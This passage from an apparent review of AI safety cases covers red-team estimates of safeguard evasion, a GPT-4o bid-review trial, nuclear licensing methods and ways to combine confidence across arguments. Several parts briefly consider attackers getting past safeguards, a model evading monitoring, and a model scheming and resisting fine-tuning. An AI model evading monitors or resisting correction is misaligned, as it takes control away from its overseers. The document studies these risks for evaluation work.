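2. Red-team members try to get the protected model to answer these requests. The developer records how many answers each person gets and how long it takes.
3. The developer adds the time that users would lose to account bans, which a separate test measures, and extends the results into a smooth curve.
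4. Experts estimate how many people would attempt the harm each year, how long they would persist, how likely they would be to succeed and how much damage a success would do.

The safeguards work by slowing attackers down, which leads some to give up. Suppose a user makes Q requests a day with the unprotected model, so r requests take r ÷ Q days. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days, the user needs r ÷ Q + E(r) days to reach the same chance of success.

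Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 people a year make an attempt, and that anyone who works with the unprotected model for 30 days has a 10% chance of success. If half of them would last that long, there is one success a year. If evading the safeguards takes 60 more days, and a tenth of them would last the full 90 days, there are 0.2 successes a year. If 0.1 successes a year would happen without AI, the model adds 0.9 a year without safeguards and 0.1 with them.

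The answer depends heavily on how many people would persist for 90 days, which nobody has measured. If 30% would persist instead of 10%, the model adds 0.5 successes a year, five times as many. If attackers find a trick the red team missed and need only five days to evade the safeguards, most of the benefit disappears.

Clymer and colleagues deal with the second danger by continuing the red-team tests after release and giving the developer a month to fix any serious weakness. In a simulation with example figures, the risk exceeded the threshold three months after all the safeguards failed. The developer would therefore have time to fix the weakness if attackers need months of help, but not if they need only a few days. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast attacks for future work.

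This evidence supports the claim much more directly than a benchmark score does. The testers attack a system similar to the one the public will use, and the result changes if the developer weakens a filter. But the developer still has to show that the requests are representative, that the red team is better at evasion than real novices, and that the model behaves the same way after deployment. In the example, only expert opinion supports the first of these points and the figures in the risk model.

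Representative requests are especially hard to choose when there are many ways to cause the harm. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a request that should be unusually easy to get past the safeguards, perhaps because it resembles harmless work. If the red team can't get help with that request, users probably can't get help with other harmful ones. This is another upper-bound argument, and it fails if some other harmful request is even easier to get past the safeguards.

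The authors call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and advise caution when a safety case is sensitive to the model's details. The example also covers only novices with less than $30,000, so a developer would need a separate argument for experts and well-funded groups.

### A small difference in a tender trial

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, also try to build evidence for one deployment, a government pilot in which GPT-4o replaces one of the two people who review each bid for a government contract. There are no certified correct scores for bids, so they claim only that the new arrangement is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one.

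The main evidence is a test on 200 synthetic bids. Pairs of human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.8% for pairs of one human and the AI. Lee and colleagues conclude that the new arrangement is slightly better and that the government can safely adopt it.

A difference of 0.2 percentage points in 200 bids is less than half a bid. The paper mentions confidence intervals but doesn't report one for the difference. If each bid counted once and the two sets of results were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 3.5 points better to 3.1 points worse. The AI could therefore have doubled the rate of inconsistency.

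This interval is rough. Both kinds of pair reviewed the same bids, so a bid-by-bid comparison might give a narrower interval. It is also unclear what the percentages count, because 2.8% of 200 bids is 5.6, which is not a whole number. The percentages may be averages over several scores for each bid.

The paper also sets an acceptance limit of 5% and reports that the AI pairs were below it with 95% confidence. If the limit applies to the rate of inconsistency, 200 bids aren't quite enough to support that claim, because the one-sided upper bound would be about 5.2% for five inconsistent bids and 5.8% for six. If it applies instead to the difference between the two arrangements, the rough interval is inside the limit, but the limit would also allow an increase from 3% to almost 8%, which is generous for a claim of "no worse".

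The researchers would need about 1,500 bids to show that the AI added no more than one percentage point, assuming the observed rates stayed the same and the two sets of results were independent.

More synthetic bids would not make the test more like the real workload. The researchers based the bids on past scoring rules, so the test may lack the long, badly written or unusual bids that cause real disputes. Real bidders also have a reason to write text that misleads an AI reviewer. The department could check how the AI handles real bids by having it review live ones alongside two human reviewers, without letting its scores affect the outcome.

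Consistency is also only part of the claim, because two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. With AI, the same model reviews every bid, so a bias against small companies, for example, would affect all the reviews. Human reviewers have biases too, but a department's many reviewers are less likely to all share the same one. If the supplier updates the model, the department will need to repeat the test.

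### How much access a developer would have to remove

How a developer releases a model can matter more than a small difference in its score. Anterola and colleagues account for this by multiplying their estimate of expected harm by a factor that depends on the release condition. The factor is 1 for public access. For any other condition, it is the harm the model would add under that condition relative to the harm it would add under public access. The next table gives their figures for a model like Mythos Preview.

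| Release condition | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Almost 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The ranges differ by attacker because the authors assume that identity checks would stop nearly all low-skill criminals but that a government's hackers could often pose as legitimate customers.

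Dividing a benchmark of $1 billion by $67.9 billion gives the largest acceptable multiplier, about 0.015. A developer would therefore have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access. This is a target for an audit, and it doesn't show that any existing system of vetting and monitoring achieves it. The multipliers in the table are the authors' own priors and aren't based on measurements.

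The target is also as uncertain as the estimate of harm. The target would be about 7% with the low baseline for cybercrime and about 0.7% with the high one. The original calculation also leaves out the possibility that attackers who are already active become more successful. Including it would lower the central figure to about 0.6%.

To see what an auditor would have to check, it helps to break the multiplier down as the authors do:

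multiplier = access × capability × speed × detection failure + leakage

Suppose vetting lets in 10% of the attackers who would use a public version. They get the model's full capability, but rate limits halve the number of attacks they can make, and monitoring misses 20% of their misuse. Multiplying these fractions gives 1%. If stolen accounts and other leaks add 0.5%, the total is 1.5%, which just meets the target. If leaks added 2% instead, no improvement in vetting or monitoring would be enough to meet the target.

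The estimate for vetted users looks safely below $1 billion, but it depends on keeping out almost all ordinary criminals. It is based on the assumption that these criminals' exposure falls to between 0.1% and 0.5% of what it would be with public access. If it fell only to 2%, the added harm would be about $1.2 billion, over the benchmark. An auditor would need to measure how often the identity checks accept false documents, how often users get past the filters and monitoring, and how many accounts criminals steal or buy.

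## How nuclear licensing applies general results to a particular plant

A reactor supplier has much the same problem as an AI developer with a benchmark score. It can show that a design is safe under assumed conditions, but a utility will build the plant at a particular site, with its own coastline, nearby town and grid connection. Most of the experiments supporting the design also used equipment far smaller than a reactor. Regulators have procedures for applying generic safety findings to a specific site and small-scale results to a full-size plant.

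### One design, many sites

In the UK, a supplier can ask the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) to assess a design before anyone applies to build it at a particular site. ONR's *New Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) explains how this Generic Design Assessment works. The supplier defines a generic site envelope, which is the range of site conditions in which the plant is meant to operate safely. The envelope can be as broad or narrow as the supplier likes, but it must be unambiguous. It covers:

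- the heat sink, such as the sea or a river, that carries away waste heat
- the type and reliability of the grid connection
- how many people live nearby, and where
- external hazards such as floods, including changes in sea level over the plant's life
- the weather and the distance to the boundary fence, which affect the radiation dose to people outside

If ONR accepts the safety case, it issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation. A company that wants to build the plant still needs a licence for its site, and applying for one involves rigorously comparing the site with the envelope. If the site falls inside the envelope, licensing should go faster. If it falls outside, the applicant has to show that the plant is acceptable there, which may take more safety analysis, a redesign or both.

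Suppose the envelope allows for floods of up to 4 metres, but the applicant must consider floods of up to 4.5 metres at the site. The applicant could show that the essential equipment stays dry at 4.5 metres, or it could raise the buildings. This would take more work if the extra half metre disabled all the emergency generators than if it disabled only a spare pump. ONR therefore wants the supplier to understand how sensitive the design is to the size of each hazard, as well as whether it survives the assumed size.

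ONR also expects the supplier to give each assumption behind its safety case a unique label, grade it by its importance to safety, and pass the whole set to the future operator. Otherwise an operator might test a valve every two years without knowing that the safety case assumed yearly tests. In earlier assessments, suppliers had trouble setting up the processes for this, and ONR had to increase its oversight.

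In the US, the NRC similarly certifies a design first, and a company then applies for a combined licence to build and operate a plant that uses it. According to the NRC's *Information Needed for a Combined License Application Referencing a Certified Design*, the agency has by then reviewed a significant portion of the plant, and the application covers the rest. The applicant must also show that the site falls within the conditions assumed in the certification. If it doesn't, the applicant needs an exemption, supported by further analysis.

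### From a small test to a full-size reactor

Engineers test a reactor's emergency cooling by simulating a main pipe break with computer codes, rather than by breaking the pipe in a working reactor. They check the codes against experiments in smaller facilities. The NRC describes this process for developers of these methods in Regulatory Guide 1.203. A companion document, *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005), covers what the NRC's own reviewers should look for.

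Analysts start by specifying the accident and the quantity that matters for safety. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks, water escapes and the fuel heats up. The main quantity is the peak cladding temperature, the highest temperature reached by the metal tubes around the fuel. Experts list the physical processes and rank them by how much they affect this temperature. The computer code needs an accurate, thoroughly tested model of each important process, but can model the others more roughly. Early rankings rely heavily on opinion, so the NRC wants developers to revise them as experiments and calculations come in.

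A ranking applies to one type of accident in one type of plant. For example, different processes matter in large and small pipe breaks, so engineers used separate codes for the two. Westinghouse has since developed a single method for breaks of every size, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

Developers then check the code against two kinds of experiment. Separate-effects tests isolate one process, such as how quickly steam cools a hot rod. Integral tests reproduce much of the plant in miniature to check that the code gets the interactions between processes right. The tests must cover the full range of accident conditions, because many of the formulas in the code are fits to data and may be wrong outside the range of those data. Newton's law of cooling, for instance, holds only when the hot surface loses little of its heat by radiation.

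A small facility can't behave like the plant in every respect. Engineers compare the two using dimensionless numbers, which are ratios that have no units. The Froude number compares a flow's momentum with gravity, and the Reynolds number compares it with friction inside the fluid:

- Froude number = speed ÷ √(gravity × length)
- Reynolds number = speed × length ÷ viscosity

A quarter-scale model using the same water must run at half the plant's flow speed to match its Froude number, but at four times the plant's speed to match its Reynolds number. Engineers therefore match the number that governs the more important process. If steam and water separate into layers, for example, gravity probably matters more, so they would match the Froude number.

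Every such compromise distorts the test. Suppose a facility is as tall as the plant but its pipes are a tenth as wide. Each pipe has a hundredth of the cross-section but a tenth of the circumference, so each litre of water touches ten times as much wall. Heat stored in the metal will therefore warm the water far more than it would in the plant. Engineers have to estimate how this affects the result and include it in the uncertainty.

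Scaling analysis is useful because a plant can be much larger than any experiment and still lie within the experiments' range in dimensionless terms. The NRC asks developers to show that their data bound the plant's expected behaviour in these terms. The NRC's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989) advises against extending fitted formulas beyond the data. A developer who does so anyway must estimate the resulting error, using the basic laws of physics as a guide.

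A code can also give the right answer for the wrong reasons. In one study of a large pipe break, a code predicted the peak temperature well while water refilled the core, but was wrong about how much of the core was filled with steam, which strongly affects that temperature. Two errors had cancelled, and they might not cancel in a full-size plant. Reviewers therefore check the code against every important measurement in a test, not just the peak temperature.

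They also expect all the checks to use a single frozen version of the code, because even a small change can affect results that seem unrelated to it. A developer who later changes one formula may not have to repeat every check. The nuclear industry complained about that burden while the guide was in draft, and NRC staff added a graded approach, in which the amount of review depends on how new the change is, how complex the accident is, how pessimistic the calculation is and how much the plant has changed.

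General-purpose codes must come with a stated range of use. Even inside that range, an operator has to justify the code for its own plant and show that the total uncertainty is smaller than the margin to the limit. If the code predicts a temperature of 1,050°C and the limit is about 1,204°C, the uncertainty has to be less than about 154°C.

### Pessimistic assumptions and best estimates

That limit of 1,204°C (2,200°F) on cladding temperature comes from a 1974 US regulation, 10 CFR 50.46. Operators originally had to use deliberately pessimistic rules, called Appendix K, to show that they met it. Under one of these rules, they must assume that the fuel gives off 20% more heat after shutdown than the standard of the time gave.

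Years of experiments showed that calculations under these rules greatly overestimated the temperature. The NRC found that the rules were restricting how some plants could run without making them safer. They also drew experts away from real safety problems into calculations based on assumptions known to be physically wrong. Since September 1988, the NRC has also let operators use a best estimate of what would really happen, as long as they quantify its uncertainty and show a high probability of staying within the limits.

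Pessimistic assumptions let analysts avoid estimating how likely each condition is, but it isn't always clear which assumption is pessimistic. A larger break loses water faster, but it also lowers the pressure sooner, which lets the low-pressure emergency pumps start earlier. The worst break may therefore be a medium-sized one. *An information geometry approach for robustness analysis in uncertainty quantification* (2020), which studies such a break in a French computer code, points out that a pessimistic approach is hard to apply when inputs interact or when their effects change direction. Using one pessimistic formula also doesn't make the whole calculation pessimistic, since another part may err the other way.

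Analysts can also combine the two approaches. *The ICSCREAM methodology* (2020) draws some inputs at random from their probability distributions and looks for the most damaging values of the others. A single simulation can take a long time, so the analysts fit a fast statistical approximation to a first batch of runs and use it in the search.

### The highest of 59 runs

For a best estimate, analysts usually aim for the 95/95 criterion, which means having 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible outcomes are below the calculated bound. They give each uncertain input a probability distribution, draw a value for every input at random, run the code and repeat. (The instrument error in the trip setpoint is a separate matter, because the calculation starts protective action at the analytical limit.)

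Wilks's method tells them how many runs they need. By definition, each run has a 95% chance of coming out below the 95th percentile. The chance that all n runs do so is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485

So in about 95% of such studies, at least one of the 59 runs is above the 95th percentile, and the highest run can serve as the bound. The arithmetic is the same as for a model that fails all 59 attempts. The method works for any shape of distribution and any number of uncertain inputs, so it suits codes with dozens of uncertain inputs. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) credits the German nuclear safety institute GRS with bringing the method into nuclear engineering in the early 1990s.

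The highest of 59 values varies a lot from one study to the next. Suppose the temperatures follow a normal distribution with a mean of 900°C and a standard deviation of 80°C, so that the 95th percentile is 1,032°C. The bound would exceed about 1,081°C in half of all studies and 1,150°C in one in twenty. Most operators would therefore get a bound well above the true percentile.

Pál and Makai, in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, treat this as a serious weakness, because repeating the analysis may well give a higher value. If the repeat uses the same number of runs, the chance of a higher value is exactly one half. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) concludes that the method is neither repeatable nor objective.

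The criticism is fair about repeatability, but the 95% confidence is still valid for an analyst who does one set of runs and reports the result. It isn't valid if the analyst does two sets and reports the lower of the two bounds, which is below the 95th percentile about 9.5% of the time. More runs make the result vary less. With 93 runs the analyst can use the second-highest value, and with 124 the third-highest, at the same confidence level.

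The rules also limit how much the cladding may oxidise. With 59 runs, the highest temperature and the highest oxidation each bound 95% of outcomes, but up to 10% of outcomes could exceed one or the other. Pál and Makai's version of the formula covers two or more limits, and requires 93 runs for two.

More runs don't correct an error that affects all of them, such as leaving an important process out of the code, choosing too narrow a range for an input, or dividing the reactor into sections that are too coarse. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* makes clear that its statistics deal only with uncertainty in the code, which is one part of the total uncertainty. Analysts can at least test how much their choice of input distributions matters. The 2020 study of the French code shifts the distribution of one input at a time and estimates how far the 95th percentile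 moves, without any new runs. Meeting the criterion also doesn't show how hot the fuel gets in the other 5% of outcomes.

### Parameter, model and completeness uncertainty

Plants use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often accidents happen, which a code that models a single accident can't do. The assessment combines failure rates, such as those of pumps, valves and operators, into an estimated frequency of core damage. The NRC's guidance on uncertainty in these assessments, NUREG-1855, separates three kinds of uncertainty because each needs a different treatment.

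Parameter uncertainty concerns the numbers in the model, such as how often a valve fails. Analysts give each number a distribution and carry it through the calculation. They have to be careful with identical parts. Suppose a type of valve has a failure probability of either 0.1% or 1.9%, and both are equally likely, so the average is 1%. If an accident requires two such valves to fail, squaring the average gives 1 in 10,000. But both valves have the same unknown failure rate, so the right answer is the average of the two squares:

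(0.001² + 0.019²) ÷ 2 ≈ 1.8 in 10,000

Model uncertainty arises when experts disagree about how something works, such as how a pump's seals fail once they lose their cooling. Analysts usually rerun the assessment with each credible model and see whether the decision changes. If it does, they have to defend their choice of model.

Completeness uncertainty concerns what the assessment leaves out. If analysts know about a gap, such as not having modelled fires, they can put an upper limit on the missing risk or restrict the decision to matters that fires don't affect. They can't calculate the risk from dangers that nobody has thought of, so plants rely on safety margins, monitoring and several independent layers of protection.

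Specialists in nuclear waste divide uncertainty in a similar way. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency held a workshop on uncertainty in safety cases in Stockholm in 2004, and its proceedings distinguish uncertainty about scenarios, models and parameters. Scenarios get their own category because a waste repository has to work for far longer than anyone can study it.

Over such long periods, greater uncertainty about timing can also make the risk look smaller, an effect known as risk dilution. Suppose a leak would expose people nearby to 10 units of radiation a year for a century. If it could start at any time in the next 1,000 years, the expected dose in a typical year is about 1 unit. If it could start at any time in the next 10,000 years, the expected dose is about 0.1 units. The added uncertainty makes the risk in any one year look ten times smaller, but the leak would be just as harmful to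 the people who live through it.

### When AI is part of the plant

Nuclear regulators are now also considering AI as a component of plants, for example to inspect images for cracks or to predict when a pump needs maintenance. ONR commissioned a study of the subject, and the result, Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), is sceptical about proving that such a component is reliable. (It gives the consultants' views and is not ONR policy.)

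Engineers normally check software against a specification, which describes what the software should do for every input. Adelard argues that anyone who could write one for recognising a crack probably wouldn't need AI. The training data serve as the specification instead, and they may not match what the designers intended.

If a fixed program fails on an input, it should in principle fail the same way each time it gets that input. But nobody can work out which inputs cause an AI model to fail, so the study recommends treating its failures as random. Engineers can then talk about a failure rate, but the rate is still hard to measure because the model's output can change abruptly between two similar inputs. Correct answers on both don't show that the model will be correct on everything in between.

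The study concludes that an AI component can't currently match the reliability of conventional software. Operators may still be able to use one, because UK law requires them to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and a component that fails fairly often could lower the overall risk. The study therefore recommends assessing the whole system around the component, including the people who use it and any automatic monitors.

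Suppose a human inspector misses 10% of cracks and an AI system misses 20%. If they work independently and the plant acts on either one's warning, they miss only 2%. But if the inspector comes to trust the system and looks only at the images it flags, together they miss 28%, which is worse than the inspector alone. Adelard warns that putting a person in charge of an AI system helps only if that person can recognise a failure and step in successfully. The AI system is equally accurate in both cases, so testing it alone wouldn't reveal the difference.

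### What carries over to AI evaluation

Several steps in nuclear licensing have close counterparts in AI evaluation.

| Nuclear step | Closest AI counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Site envelope | A stated range of users, tools, budgets and safeguards | Users can build new tools after release |
| List of assumptions for the operator | Conditions for companies that build products on the model | Developers may not see how others use the model |
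| Ranking of physical processes | Ranking of the skills an attack requires | No physical laws to reveal a missing skill |
| Separate-effects and integral tests | Tests of single skills and simulated whole attacks | No reliable way to predict one from the other |
| Scaling analysis | None | No dimensionless numbers for difficulty |
| Frozen code | Fixed version of the model and its software | None, if the developer really keeps them fixed |
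| 95/95 criterion | Randomly chosen test conditions | Attackers choose their own conditions |

An AI developer could adopt the site envelope almost unchanged. It could state that its evidence covers, say, vetted users with the standard tools and up to 100 million tokens per task, and treat anything else as outside the envelope until it has done more tests. The hard part is keeping users inside the envelope, because people will try new things with a model, whereas a site's flood level doesn't depend on what the licence assumed. Ziosi and colleagues note that what a frontier model can do depends on its prompts, its tools and the systems connected to it, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. A developer can't enforce an envelope once it has published the model's weights.

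Comparing separate-effects and integral tests would expose some weak arguments in AI safety cases. Anterola and colleagues estimated the success rate of attacks on large companies in two ways. The rate from simulating whole attacks was seven times the rate from multiplying the chances of success in each phase. Reviewers would not accept a reactor code with a mismatch that large between its parts and the whole without an explanation. The two AI estimates may describe different attacks, but then at least one is the wrong basis for the threshold.

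The lack of a scaling analysis is a more fundamental problem. Engineers can apply results from a small test facility to a reactor because the same equations govern both. No such equations connect a simulated network of 20 computers to a real company. GPT-5.6 Sol's opposite results on AISI's two networks show that simple extrapolation can fail even between two simulations. Developers could still test how well their results generalize by predicting a model's score on a new network before running the test, then publishing the prediction errors. This would show how accurate their predictions are for similar networks, but not for much harder ones.

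Small changes are also harder to handle in AI. An engineer who corrects one heat-transfer formula knows which calculations use it and can repeat only the tests affected by the correction. Adelard points out that retraining changes an AI model's behaviour on all inputs, and that predicting the effects is infeasible for all but the simplest models. A developer therefore has little basis for repeating only some tests after an update, unless it has evidence from earlier updates that the other scores stay the same.

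A developer could apply the 95/95 criterion to a model by listing the combinations of prompts, tools and budgets that users might plausibly try, drawing 59 at random and testing the model with each. If the highest score was 30%, the developer could be 95% confident that at least 95% of the combinations would score no more than 30%. That might be good enough for ordinary users, but an attacker can keep trying combinations until they find one of the other 5%. Reactor licensing doesn't face this problem, because an accident happens under one set of conditions that nobody selected for being the worst.

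The mixed approach in *The ICSCREAM methodology* fits this situation better. Testers would search for the most dangerous values of whatever the attacker controls, such as prompts, tools and budget, and draw at random only what the attacker can't choose, such as which flaws a target network has.

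## Combining doubts across the whole argument

A safety case for an AI model depends on many claims at once, so a developer can be fairly sure of each one and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

### How safe and how sure

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare a safety case to a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sunshine, and such predictions have been wrong one time in 20, a listener can be 95% confident in this one. A safety claim may also contain a probability, for example that the chance of a billion-dollar attack this year is at most 1%. The reader then has two numbers to consider: the 1% in the claim, and their confidence that the argument for it is right. (Confidence here is a degree of belief, unlike the confidence bound on a test score.)

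Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, combine the two numbers like this, where doubt is 1 minus confidence:

overall risk = confidence × risk if the argument is right + doubt × risk if the argument is wrong

Developers rarely know the risk if the argument is wrong, so the cautious choice is to assume that harm is then certain. If x is the doubt and y is the highest probability of harm that the claim allows, the worst case is:

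(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

For 95% confidence in "at most 1%", the guaranteed upper bound is 0.05 + 0.01 − 0.0005, or about 6%, roughly six times the claimed 1%.

| Claimed probability of harm | Confidence in the claim | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% | 95% | 5.95% |
| At most 0.001% | 95% | 5.00% |
| At most 1% | 99.9% | 1.10% |
| Zero | 90% | 10% |
| At most 2% | 97% | 4.94% |

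Making the claim a thousand times stronger barely changes the result if confidence stays at 95%. To guarantee the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues used as an example, a developer would need less than 0.1% doubt, no matter how strong its claim is. Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer can choose between a very strong claim and a weaker one that it can support better, and in the last two rows the weaker claim gives the better guarantee.

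It is very pessimistic to assume that harm is certain if the argument is wrong. If a wrong argument meant only a 10% chance of harm, 95% confidence in an argument that the risk is at most 1% would give an overall risk of at most 1.45%. But a developer needs separate evidence for that 10%, such as monitoring that would stop most attacks even if the model turned out to be capable of them.

Confidence from other evidence also makes test results more informative. Ten failed attacks alone gave only a 52% chance that the next ten would fail too, if every success rate seemed equally likely beforehand. If the testers already had good reason to be 90% confident that the model can't do the attack at all, the chance would be 99.5%. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that aviation relies on this effect. If engineers are 95% sure that software has no critical faults,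 they can expect it to run without failure for about ten times as long as they have tested it. They also initially need assurance for only a few aircraft over a few months, and can then use the operating record to justify further operation.

### The Assurance 2.0 method

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and judging safety cases. They proposed it in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) because traditional methods were working poorly for new kinds of system, such as autonomous vehicles that use machine learning. The goal is a case so thorough that no credible new information would change the decision.

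The method first requires the subclaims at each step to logically guarantee the claim above them. Showing that a model can't help with phishing, ransomware or network intrusion doesn't prove that it can't help with cybercrime, because there are other kinds. The writer has to add a side-claim that the list is complete, which gives reviewers something definite to challenge.

Next, reviewers ask how much the evidence should change their minds. One measure divides the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. If a test clears 90% of harmless models and 20% of dangerous ones, a pass has a ratio of 4.5. If the testers gave every model such poor tools that it was bound to score low, the ratio would be 1, and a low score would provide no evidence of safety, even if everyone was already confident that the model was safe.

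Bloomfield and Rushby also separate a measurement from the useful conclusion someone draws from it. In the Second World War, the US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in returning planes and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The engines needed more armour even though they had fewer holes, because planes with badly damaged engines hadn't come back. In AI, the measurement might be that a model solved 12% of simulated break-ins, and the useful conclusion that it can't break into a real company. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby complain that AI evaluation lacks theories to justify this step.

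Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or a step. An unresolved defeater leaves the claim it targets unsupported, along with every claim above it. The developer must refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or accept it as a residual doubt after showing that the risk is small. Small doubts can still add up, so ten unresolved warnings from a code checker might be acceptable, but not 100. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate a probability for the case only after it has passed these checks.

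### Seven components at 99.3%

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on the *Safety case template for frontier AI*, which argues that a model is unable to add unacceptable cyber risk. They expanded its claim about novel cyberattacks, the one that Feakins and colleagues had criticised for lacking an argument. In their hypothetical version, the developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This depends on three subclaims:

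- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
- Staff update the safety case within five days of detection.
- The company takes the model offline within one day of the safety claim becoming false.

Each subclaim has its own evidence and a side-claim, such as that a successful shutdown drill represents real conditions. A further side-claim says that the three stages follow each other without delay. That makes seven components, and some are easy to doubt, because attackers try to avoid detection and a drill doesn't show that executives would withdraw a profitable product.

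In an example with invented inputs, confidence in the three subclaims was 48%, 81% and 56%. Multiplying these gives about 22% confidence in the whole argument. A more cautious method adds up the doubts instead. They total 52% + 19% + 44% = 115%, which leaves no confidence in the argument.

Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from a target of 95% for the whole fragment. If all seven components are equally certain, each needs about 99.3%:

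- product: 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95
- sum of doubts: 7 × 0.7% ≈ 5%

They doubt that anyone could justify 99.3% confidence in claims about future events, such as what executives would do in an emergency. A complete safety case would also have many more components, and 70 components at 99.3% each multiply to only 61%. Even 95% confidence overall leaves a worst-case risk of at least 5%.

Both methods also tend to give more thorough arguments a lower total. Splitting one vague step into five well-supported ones improves the argument but usually lowers the total, because it adds components. Assurance 2.0 lets analysts raise the result by hand to correct for this, but Barrett and colleagues note that such adjustments are subjective and make cases harder to compare.

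### Language models as a panel of experts

To get a probability for each component, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. They replaced the experts with 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, each given a role such as economist or policy analyst. The panel stopped when the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final average gave more weight to panellists whose answers changed less between rounds.

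The researchers validated the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The site had posted the questions after the model's training data ended, and the answers were known by the time of the test. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, meaning that its probabilities came closer to how often the events happened, even though the human forecasters had access to more recent news. The panel tended to be wrong more often when its members disagreed more, though this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

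A panel can be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If the answer to 40% of the questions was yes, a panel that said 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated but useless. The actual panel gave less extreme probabilities than Metaculus. Its questions were also general, so the results don't show how well it judges doubts about a safety case.

The researchers then asked about eight defeaters from the cyber template. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%. Two of these were that serious attacks may stay undisclosed and that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down. The panel gave a probability of only 19% to a model scheming and resisting fine-tuning. The standard deviations over ten repetitions were 4 to 7 points, which shows that the method is repeatable, but 50 copies of one model have the same training and may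 make the same mistakes. Barrett and colleagues suggest combining the models with human experts.

The estimates could still help a safety team decide what to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues recommend starting with the doubts that are most likely to be right, would do the most damage to the argument, and take the least work to check.

### One flaw in several tests

Combining the panel's estimates requires an assumption about how the eight defeaters are related. If they were independent, the chance that all are unfounded would be about 0.03%. If they tended to be true or false together, that chance could be as high as 27%.

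Barrett and colleagues write that both of their methods assume independence, but adding the doubts doesn't require it. The chance that at least one claim is false is at most the sum of the separate chances, however the claims are related. Seven components at 99.3% confidence each therefore give at least 95% overall, and would give 99.3% if they could only fail together. Bloomfield and Rushby add that multiplying is also correct for the seven-day example without independence. The confidence in each stage is already conditional on the earlier stages having worked, so the 22% is exact for those inputs.

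When every claim has to be true, a shared cause of failure can make the whole argument more likely to hold than the product of the claims' individual probabilities suggests. But a shared cause also makes tests that are supposed to back each other up less reliable as a group, because they are more likely to fail together. Suppose a developer runs three evaluations, each with a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If they err independently, all three miss it only 0.1% of the time.

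Now suppose that half of that 10% comes from weak elicitation. There is a 5% chance that the testers' tools and prompts are so poor that all three evaluations miss the model. Otherwise each one misses it about 5.3% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all three miss it is then:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5.0%

That is 50 times as high, although each evaluation is as accurate as before. Ten more evaluations with the same tools would still leave the chance of missing the model at 5%. Having a second team check the elicitation would help more. If that halved the chance of weak elicitation, the chance of missing the model would fall to about 2.5%.

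Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example from software, where programmers and testers work from the same specification. If the specification is wrong, the program and the tests may be wrong in the same way. In a calculation with invented inputs, a faulty program passes its tests 33% of the time. Checking first that the specification is clear enough to test reduces this to 13%. AI testers have the same problem if one group's idea of how an attack works determines the tasks, the grading and the pass mark.

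### When separate lines of argument help

A second piece of evidence supports a claim most when, if the claim were false, that evidence would surprise even someone who had seen the first piece. Suppose a dangerous model has received a low score on one test. Another low score from the same testers wouldn't be surprising, because whatever lowered the first score could have lowered the second. A low score from a team with different tools, or after fine-tuning the model on similar tasks, would be more surprising.

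In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives engineers 95% confidence in a claim, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives them 90%. If the two methods fail independently, the doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, leaving 99.5% confidence. If static analysis removes only doubts that testing had already removed, confidence stays at 95%.

Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply the 99.5% by 90%, their confidence that the methods are independent, and get 89.5%. This is too pessimistic, because it is lower than the confidence from testing alone. If the methods are not independent, the engineers can still rely on the 95% from testing. The overall confidence is therefore 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

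An AI developer might combine an inability argument with monitoring, to limit the harm if the model is more capable than the tests showed. But the tests may also have underestimated its ability to evade the monitor. Restricting access to a few vetted users would be a better second safeguard, since identity checks don't become weaker if the tests underestimated the model.

The right formula therefore depends on how the subclaims are related. The next table uses Bloomfield and Rushby's example of three subclaims with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

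| Relation between the subclaims | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, dependence unknown | Sum of doubts | At least 55% |
| All must be true, independent | Product | 61% |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the risk | Average | 85% |
| Each supports the whole claim, with complete overlap | Highest value | 90% |
| Each supports the whole claim, with independent doubts | Product of doubts | 99.7% |

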